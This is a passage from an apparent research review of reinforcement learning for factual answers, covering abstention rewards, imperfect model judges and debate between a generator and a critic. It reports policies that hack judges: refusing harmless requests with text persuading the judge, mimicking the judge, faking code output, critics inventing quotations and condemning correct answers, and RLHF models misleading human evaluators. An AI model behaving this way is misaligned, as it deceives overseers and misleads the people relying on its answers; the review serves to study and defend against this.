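Under the binary reward, only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps a policy from always abstaining. The combined reward for long answers has the opposite problem. Apart from the relevance term, it scores admitting ignorance no higher than making things up, because a response with no claims gets zero for precision and detail, and so does one whose claims are all false.

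Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining in TruthRL. On CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, the model trained with a reward of −0.5 answered 57.7 percent of questions right and 26.9 percent wrong. At zero, the figures were 56.6 and 19.4 percent, and at 0.5 they were 50.5 and 15.8 percent. Raising the reward from −0.5 to zero removed about seven wrong answers for each right answer lost, but raising it from zero to 0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones.

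A refusal is more useful when it explains why the question can't be answered. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward for correct explanations, so a generic "I don't know" no longer earns full credit.

### Truer claims or more refusals?

For short answers, most of the gains come from the model declining to answer questions it used to get wrong. The figures below are percentages of all questions before and after training, and some are calculated from the published rates. The TruthRL averages cover CRAG and three other question sets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

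| Method and model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL, distilled Qwen-7B | SimpleQA | 1.7 → 1.7 | 78.0 → 57.7 | 20.3 → 40.7 |
| TruthRL, distilled Qwen-7B | SimpleQA | 1.7 → 1.3 | 78.0 → 61.0 | 20.3 → 37.7 |
| Binary reward, Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 20.4 → 18.0 | 71.2 → 26.8 | 8.4 → 55.2 |
| TruthRL, Llama-3.1-8B | Four sets, from memory | 32.1 → 31.0 | 53.1 → 20.5 | 14.8 → 48.5 |
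| TruthRL, Llama-3.1-8B | Four sets, with documents | 37.7 → 44.4 | 54.1 → 18.8 | 8.2 → 36.8 |
| TruthRL, Qwen2.5-7B | Four sets, with documents | 38.6 → 37.6 | 46.5 → 14.6 | 14.9 → 47.8 |

In Ren and colleagues' own comparison on SimpleQA, TruthRL came within 3.3 points of KnowRL's rate of wrong answers without checking any facts in the reasoning trace. This is further evidence that KnowRL's fact check contributed little.

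Only Llama with retrieved documents gave clearly more right answers, and rewarding right answers without crediting abstention raised its accuracy further, to 52.2 percent. That gain probably reflects better use of the documents. Abstaining on the right questions is still an improvement. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the binary reward raised accuracy on attempted questions from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was about the same as before training (20.2 and 20.6 percent), so the model had not forgotten what it knew. But *KARL* (2026) warns that methods with explicit abstention still refuse too often and lose accuracy overall.

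In long answers such as biographies, the binary reward cut incorrect claims from about 21 to 5 per response while keeping the correct ones. In the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, models trained with any version of the reward made fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones than the original model. Only the two versions that rewarded relevance and put little or no weight on detail also kept the win rate above 50 percent, so it matters whether others can reproduce those results.

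### Independent reproduction

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for improving factuality, including KnowRL and the combined reward, but could not fully reproduce any of them. On a shared set of tests with one base model, no method significantly outperformed the untrained model, apart from an artifact of one-word answers and a small gain for the combined reward. That gain was on biographies, where the combined reward scored 0.342 on a measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model, when irrelevant claims were excluded.

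The test of the combined reward was much weaker than the original experiment. The researchers trained twice, each time for 400 steps, about 11 percent of the published number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The first run also left out the relevance term. In that run, precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The published rise in precision was from 25.9 to 47.1 percent. The second run used the full reward and had similar results. The results on the shared tests come from this second run. Together, the two runs neither confirm nor refute the original result.

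The second run also shows that training on long answers can affect short ones. On SimpleQA, abstentions fell from 81 to 41 percent and wrong answers rose from 15 to 53 percent. Almost all of this change was already present after the imitation stage, so the reward did not cause it. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36 percent of the trained model's biographies. The other methods that wrote long answers had similar or higher rates, so there is no sign that this short run taught the model to add such claims.

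The researchers tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions and reproduced the reported improvement, with accuracy on the questions it answered rising from 2.0 to 5.7 percent. But refusals rose from 10 to 93 percent, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two. Several of the researchers' own training runs also ended in near-total refusal, though a run with the published settings and an initial imitation stage did not. A model that is right about 2 percent of the time gets the most from KnowRL's answer reward by refusing almost everything.

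## What does a model learn when another model judges its reasoning?

When a question has no reference answer and checking claims is too slow, a developer can use a judge model's verdict as the reward. Any judge will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. How much these errors harm the model being trained depends less on how often the judge errs than on whether training can move the model toward the wrong answers the judge accepts. Most of the evidence concerns mathematical answers or judges' verdicts on open-ended writing.

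### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose that a judge gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. These rates are also the expected rewards for right and wrong answers, so the advantage of being right is

$$J = E[r \mid \text{right}] - E[r \mid \text{wrong}] = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

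A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that flips a coin has a J of 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Rate or Fate?* that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the expected difference in advantage between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ. Right answers therefore become more common if J is positive and less common if it is negative, while training favors neither right nor wrong answers if J is zero.

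Random errors shrink J. If each verdict flips with probability ε, J becomes (1 − 2ε)J. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 has a J of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and flipping a fifth of its verdicts at random reduces that to 0.42. Training still favors right answers, but more weakly. In theory, a noisy judge should eventually produce the same accuracy as a perfect one, as long as J is positive. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, learning reversed direction where J crossed zero.

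Real training runs stop after a fixed time, so slower learning usually means lower accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems when the rewards for 40 percent of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 percent when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, which J alone would not predict.

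Pretraining seems to explain part of that difference. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Llama models trained on mathematics did worse on new problems once half the training labels were wrong. The models' training rewards barely changed with the share of wrong labels, which suggests that they were memorizing those labels. Qwen models, which had seen more mathematics in pretraining, coped better but had the same trouble with graph problems.

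A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If FPR is the false-positive rate and J is the true-positive rate minus FPR, then (r − FPR)/J has the same expected value as the reward from a perfect judge. GRPO's advantages don't change when rewards are shifted and scaled this way, so the correction has to come after GRPO computes them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops such corrections for GRPO training. According to Gupta and Joshi, real checkers yielded gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward, and nobody has tested the method on errors that a policy can exploit.

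### How training closes the gap

The formula for J treats all wrong answers alike, but a judge usually catches some mistakes and misses others. Suppose a policy answers the *Frankenstein* question with "London" half the time, and the judge accepts that answer 90 percent of the time. In 48 percent of responses, the policy names an arbitrary city, which the judge accepts 10 percent of the time. In the other 2 percent, it argues that Percy Shelley wrote the book and answers "Horsham", which the judge accepts 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than "London".

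In a rough model of training, each update multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent.

| Updates | "London" (%) | Arbitrary city (%) | "Horsham" (%) | Judge accepts (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 2.0 | 51.7 | +0.77 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 90.2 | −0.05 |
| 60 | 49.4 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 92.5 | −0.05 |
| 120 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 94.8 | −0.05 |

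Training first removes the mistakes that the judge catches, and accuracy nearly doubles. The wrong answers that remain are the ones the judge accepts, so J turns negative even though the judge hasn't changed. The acceptance rate then keeps rising while accuracy collapses. The initial false positive rate was only 0.13, so a test of the judge before training would have been reassuring. If the judge accepted "Horsham" 80 percent of the time, J would settle at +0.10 and "London" would slowly become the model's main answer.

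In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced all these outcomes by training models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Checkers that made random errors or consistently rejected right answers in a certain format only delayed learning. With a checker that accepted near misses, the false positive rate reached almost 1 by about step 50, and accuracy then stopped improving.

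Other checkers accepted any response containing a particular keyword. With one keyword, which fit easily into a sound solution, accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. Another keyword led the model to write code and make up the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

Some systematic errors do little harm because the policy never learns to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests accepted some faulty programs. J stayed positive, and the share of faulty programs that passed did not grow during training.

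### Small policies and fixed judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how far training closes this gap with real judges. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve GSM8K problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and did not change during training. They saw the problem and the model's solution, but no reference answer.

Average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. The table shows five of the seven judges used to train the smaller policy. Its J values use a cut-off at which the judge initially accepted 80 percent of right answers. The later TPR is unknown, so the last column gives the largest possible J, which assumes that the judge came to accept every right answer.

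| Judge | Accuracy | Held-out answers accepted | FPR during training | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.37 → at most 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.35 → at most 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.54 → at most 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.52 → at most 0.24 |
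| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.64 → at most 0.53 |

Accuracy fell most where the gap closed completely. J is only an approximate guide here because the reward was the judge's graded score rather than a yes or no. If J were exactly zero, the policy would only drift, so the steepest falls probably mean that some wrong answers scored higher than right ones.

Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly, then added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer.

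Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, but this does not necessarily show learning. Training answers were sampled randomly, whereas the held-out test used the policy's most probable answer. In the four pairings that Wang examined, sampling had mainly become less random, so the policy more often gave the answer it already favored. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.13 on sampled answers and 0.004 on its most probable ones.

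Wang also trained both policies on correct labels to separate the effect of the judge from that of the training recipe. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, with a 95 percent interval of 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller policy's rose by 0.022, with an interval of −0.015 to 0.059, so its failure to improve under a judge may have little to do with the judge. But the judge did contribute to its large losses, because its accuracy stayed near the starting level when it was trained on correct labels.

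These policies are very small, and each pairing had only two to four runs. The held-out test had 200 problems, so a true gain of a few points could go unnoticed. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families varied widely in how easily they were fooled. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the model they assess. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did train against a weaker judge, and weakening it further sped up reward hacking.

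### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it might catch more mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge and scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, some by scoring directly and others by reasoning first. They then trained three policies against the Qwen3 judges and had the reference judge score the results.

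Policies trained with direct judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Using larger direct judges only delayed this. Policies trained with reasoning judges improved their scores from both the training judge and the reference judge, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers read the outputs of one high-scoring policy and found that it had learned to manipulate the judge. It refused harmless requests, including one for a short essay on habits worth changing, and added text that persuaded the judge that refusing was right. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to counter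 the trick did not help.

A judge's agreement with the reference judge before it was used to train policies did not reliably predict how highly the reference judge would rate those policies. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 on agreement and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, but only the reasoning judge produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. The successful judges had learned from the reference judge's own reasoning, while reasoning judges trained without it led to the usual reward hacking. The successful judges may therefore have learned the reference judge's weaknesses as well as its standards, so the same trick may have raised a policy's scores from both judges.

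A second judge is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors as judges that together they were worth about two independent votes.

### Human evaluators

Concern about persuasive wrong answers predates these experiments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model stands in for human preferences, made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. The tasks were answering questions about long stories and solving programming problems.

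Other researchers later examined the code and argued that much of the effect came from an unrealistic setup. For the story questions, the reward model never saw the story. The policy saw only the beginning, which did not contain enough information to answer in about 88 percent of cases. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could earn reward mainly by being persuasive.

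The critics reran one version of the story experiment with a newer model, revised prompts and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose above 70 percent and the hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading answers.

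The original researchers replied that they withheld the story on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. They added that training software often cuts long texts, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

A judge that cannot see the evidence has a J close to zero before training begins, so the original experiment is better evidence about evaluators who can't tell right answers from wrong ones than about ordinary human feedback. Neither side measured how often real evaluators are in that position.

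### When a cheap judge is good enough

The title of Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues' *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) seems to contradict all this. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model decided which of the weighted criteria in each question's rubric the response met. Twelve models served as judges during training, and three leading models scored the trained Qwen3 models.

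Two inexpensive choices of judge came within 1 to 3 points of the best available one on average, at an estimated grading cost about 99 percent lower than that of the leading models. Judges that agreed more closely with the leading models did not reliably produce better policies. On one set of medical questions, a policy trained with GPT-oss-20B as the judge scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT-oss-20B agreed more closely with the leading models.

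Real judges' errors aren't purely random, so the formula for random noise can't explain this success, but its derivation doesn't rule the success out. A judge with systematic errors still provides a useful training signal if J is positive and the policy doesn't find wrong answers that score higher than right ones.

Rubrics may also make judging easier. One medical criterion is that the response "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". The judge only has to look for that fact, whereas Wang's judges had to work out the right answer themselves.

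Some failures in the same experiments fit the derivation. With a very weak judge, the smallest policy ended up well below its starting score. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also got worse when a copy of itself was the judge, even though the copy agreed with the leading models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did (both had an F1 of about 0.76), and Gemma was one of the best teachers. A policy and its copy are likely to share misconceptions, which could explain the difference, but Plesner and colleagues did not investigate which errors caused it.

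They also measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, so nobody knows whether J shrank as the policies changed. Because the leading models used the same rubrics, they could not detect a policy that satisfied them but got worse in other ways.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong thing

A model trained with a rubric can do better with a judge that uses the rubric while becoming less factually correct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8 percent of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

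In the rubrics, 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something. A policy can satisfy more of these criteria by writing more, and any false statement it adds lowers its score only if a criterion forbids it. This is the reverse of FActScore's recall problem, because the rubrics measure what a response covers but mostly don't measure whether the rest is true. A more accurate judge wouldn't solve this, since it would apply the same criteria more faithfully.

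*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these effects by writing the judge's score for a response y as

$$\text{score}(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here ε is random noise and B is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long or self-congratulatory responses. Noise averages out over many responses, but a policy can learn to write responses that raise B, just as it can learn to raise true quality. Hacking occurs when the average B rises during training. Models trained to score reasoning steps have the same weakness when they overrate padded solutions.

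Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in rubric judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step to make biases harder to exploit. The judge still scores all responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. In experiments on medical and scientific rubrics, ordinary training at first raised the scores from both the training judge and a stronger judge, but the two scores later diverged. Dropping 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. The method prevents a policy from relying on any one criterion, but it can't penalize falsehoods that the rubric doesn't cover.

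### Predicting which errors a policy will find

A judge's error matters only if the policy produces the kind of response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two numbers measured before training:

$$\text{exposure} = P(\text{policy produces the pattern}) \times P(\text{judge wrongly accepts it})$$

Suppose a judge accepts one kind of empty answer 90 percent of the time, but the policy produces it only once in 1,000 responses. At 256 responses per training step, this kind earns a reward about once every four steps. The judge accepts a second kind only 30 percent of the time, but it makes up 4 percent of responses, so it earns about three rewards per step. The policy should learn the second kind first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

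The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, mathematics problems and seven judges. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted response is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage.

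The researchers had to plant the patterns because only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14. Policies without planted examples developed no exploits within 300 steps. Exposure predicts only which exploit appears first. In some runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

A policy can produce common misconceptions without anyone planting them. If it often credits Percy Shelley with *Frankenstein*, a judge trained on similar text may well accept that error, so the error's exposure could be high from the start. Lyu and colleagues did not test factual questions, but their audit would be easy to adapt. A developer could collect the untrained policy's most frequent wrong answers to questions with known answers and count how many the judge accepts.

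## Does an opposing debater make the judge's reward more reliable?

A model trained against a judge gradually finds wrong answers that the judge accepts. Judged debate adds a second model, which earns a reward when the judge rejects the first model's answer. If this opponent can point out errors that the judge would miss, the reward should keep favoring right answers for longer. The training experiments so far concern mathematical answers and judges' verdicts, and none measures whether a model's factual answers became more accurate.

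### The proposal and its key assumption

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge.

The key assumption is that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. If so, a debater who defends a false answer will usually lose to an opponent who finds the flaw, and models trained to win will learn to argue for the truth. The judge only has to recognize the flaw once a debater has pointed it out.

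The proposal also included a theorem that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle far harder questions than it could answer alone. Specifically, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Trained models don't play perfectly, so experiments are needed to find out whether the result holds for them.

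### What an opponent has to change

An opponent doesn't help just by making the judge stricter. In the earlier *Frankenstein* example, the judge accepted "London" 90 percent of the time and the argument for "Horsham" 95 percent of the time, so training slowly moved the policy toward the false answer. Suppose that a critic now attacks every answer, either with evidence about who wrote the novel or with forceful language alone. The judge might then accept the two answers at these rates:

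| What the judge reads | "London" accepted (%) | "Horsham" accepted (%) | Answer that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 90 | 95 | Horsham |
| Answer and evidence against it | 80 | 30 | London |
| Answer and forceful language against it | 45 | 50 | Horsham |

An opposing debater's evidence lowers the judge's reward for the false answer more than for the true one, so training favors the true answer instead of the false one. Forceful language lowers both rewards about equally, which makes the judge stricter but no more reliable.

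The critic earns a reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, including a right one. Its best strategy here is to use evidence against "Horsham" and forceful language against "London". The judge would then accept "London" 45 percent of the time and "Horsham" 30 percent. Training would still favor "London", the right answer, even though the judge would reject it more than half the time. Debate can therefore improve the policy's answers while the critic's arguments become less honest, and both have happened in experiments.

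### Training debaters on short stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on short stories, taken from the QuALITY dataset. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts.

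The debaters were copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained on its own speeches with a variant of DPO. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Standard DPO uses only the information that one speech was better. This variant also uses the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

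$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (r_0 - r_1)}}$$

With γ at 7, the value used for debate, rewards of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 0.80. Rewards of 0.62 and 0.60 give a target of 0.53, so the model learns very little from a near tie.

After this training, the judge chose the correct answer 4 percentage points more often than with debaters that had only imitated. The researchers also trained a "consultant", a persuader that argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. Training increased how often the consultant convinced the judge from 36 to about 50 percent, but the judge's verdicts did not become more accurate.

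Much of debate's lead over the single persuader came from showing the judge both sides. These are the judge's average accuracies over all stages of training:

| What the judge read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68 |
| Two opposing consultants' cases, scored separately and averaged | 72 |
| Both consultants' cases together | 75 |
| A debate, in which each side could reply | 77 |

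The consultants never saw each other's speeches, so at most the last 2 points could come from rebuttal. In another test, the judge was just as accurate after debates with one speech per side, where no reply was possible. The original proposal relies on rebuttal, but this experiment gives little evidence that it worked.

Training with an opponent changed what the models wrote. The trained debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than a model trained only to imitate, while the trained consultant quoted fewer. Debaters that persuaded the trained judge also tended to persuade GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.51 for consultants, which had apparently learned arguments that worked mainly on their own judge.

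The researchers assigned each debater a side, so the result is about the judge's verdicts and doesn't show whether the policy's own answers improved. The judge also couldn't read the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

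### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the policy choose its own answer to test whether debate improves the answers themselves. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge solved about 67 percent of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

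One policy plays both the generator and the critic. The generator writes a solution, and the critic reads it and writes a short critique. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sampled eight verdicts each time. The generator's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favor the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Both roles reason privately before they write, and neither the judge nor the other role sees this reasoning.

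The RLAIF baseline removes the critic, so the judge reads only the solution. A third version replaces the judge with a program that checks the final answer against a reference, which gives a rough upper limit. The researchers used the reference answers to measure accuracy in all three versions but to compute rewards only in the third.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems (%) |
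|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Verified answers | 77.3 |

Debate therefore closed 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The size of this gain is uncertain. The figures pool three runs for the baseline and four for debate, while the verified-answer figure comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but concede that this is too high. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although they are all likely to be wrong if the problem is hard.

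### A reward that stays accurate

With a critic, accuracy took longer to peak and the peak was only 2 points higher, but accuracy then stayed near it. In the baseline, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. This difference matters more than the 2 points because a judge is needed only when there are no reference answers, and without them a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A developer who trains the baseline for too long loses much more than 2 points.

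Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It is closely related to J, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. If a is the share of solutions that are correct and q is the share that the judge accepts, then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = J \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}}$$

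Suppose 75 percent of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones. It is right 77.5 percent of the time, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.34. If the acceptance rates rise to 95 and 85 percent, the judge is still right 75 percent of the time, but its MCC falls by about half, to 0.16. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss most of the decline in the reward. In the experiments, MCC fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

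In the transcripts, the baseline policy fooled the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or an opponent, writing in an authoritative tone, skipping mathematical steps and declaring problems flawed. The imitation appeared in about 90 percent of its outputs by the time training was 30 percent complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the generator did not develop a habit of imitating the judge or an opponent, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

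Tricks like these may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy trained on verified answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The baseline policy's ability to convince the judge held up better. A judge probably has much the same blind spots from one problem to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

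The critic may not account for all of the difference in stability. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained the generator. At any given step, the generator had therefore received much less training than the baseline policy, which would delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two generators also differed in what they learned to write. A baseline run with the lower learning rate would show how much of the stability came from the critic, but the researchers don't describe one.

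### How critics exploited the judge

The critics also learned to fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post with the same title as the paper, that the generator's accuracy collapsed in those runs. This is to be expected, because the generator can't learn anything from a judge that rejects every solution.

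Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, and training deducted reward from critiques that exceeded them. But a critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such constraints, debate training with current models would by default produce a critic that exploits the judge.

Telling the critic to be honest didn't prevent this. Under one prompt, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved just as it did under a prompt to make the strongest case against every solution, because its reward was 1 − r under both. Some of its objections identified steps that the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles about wording.

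The same pressure can also help the developer. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. They call this a fairly mild test because prompted behavior is easier to remove than learned behavior.

The critics behaved worst when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Critics then made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator answer the critique made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge, although the generator's replies were full of capitals, bold text and accusations. With the stronger judge, letting the generator reply had no benefit.

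Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie. The critic's job is to attack the generator's first answer as strongly as it can, and after training the developer discards the critic and keeps only that first answer. In their view, dishonest critiques matter only if they make the generator's answers worse, which they can do by obscuring real objections or by making the judge reject too many right answers.

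The critic was dishonest despite being able to recognize correct solutions. In a separate experiment with a fixed generator, it learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so correctly. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too reluctant to change its mind. Both rewards also require reference answers, which debate is meant to do without.

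### Accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment that another team ran at about the same time. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the harder problems in the MATH dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The generator became more accurate than a policy trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on verified answers. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

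The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it contained an error. In a longer version of the debate, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

These two trends are compatible because reinforcement learning compares solutions to the same problem. In the *Frankenstein* example, when the critic used its best strategy, the judge had a 45 percent chance of accepting the right answer and a 30 percent chance of accepting the wrong one. A policy can learn from that difference even though the judge usually rejects the right answer.

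Rejecting right answers also tends to do less harm than accepting wrong ones. As Elasky and colleagues note, accepting a wrong answer rewards flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This holds as long as the judge doesn't single out right answers for rejection. A critic especially good at attacking correct but unfamiliar answers could still train the policy to avoid them.

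Differences between the two experiments might explain why critics exploited the judge more in the Qwen experiment. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the team restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own runs had word limits on critiques, which may have restrained the critics. The plotted Qwen results come from one random seed, so they are better evidence that critics can exploit the judge than of how much debate raises accuracy.

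### Numbered steps and paired solutions

Kenton and colleagues also tested two ways to help the judge without adding an opponent, and both did worse than the baseline. In the first, the judge compared two solutions, and the one it preferred earned the whole reward. The policy learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness.

In the second, the generator had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length, and it lost reward for breaking the format. The researchers hoped that a judge could check short steps more easily. But accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly. They suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics, but they didn't study the outputs in detail. The orderly steps may also have made wrong solutions look more convincing.

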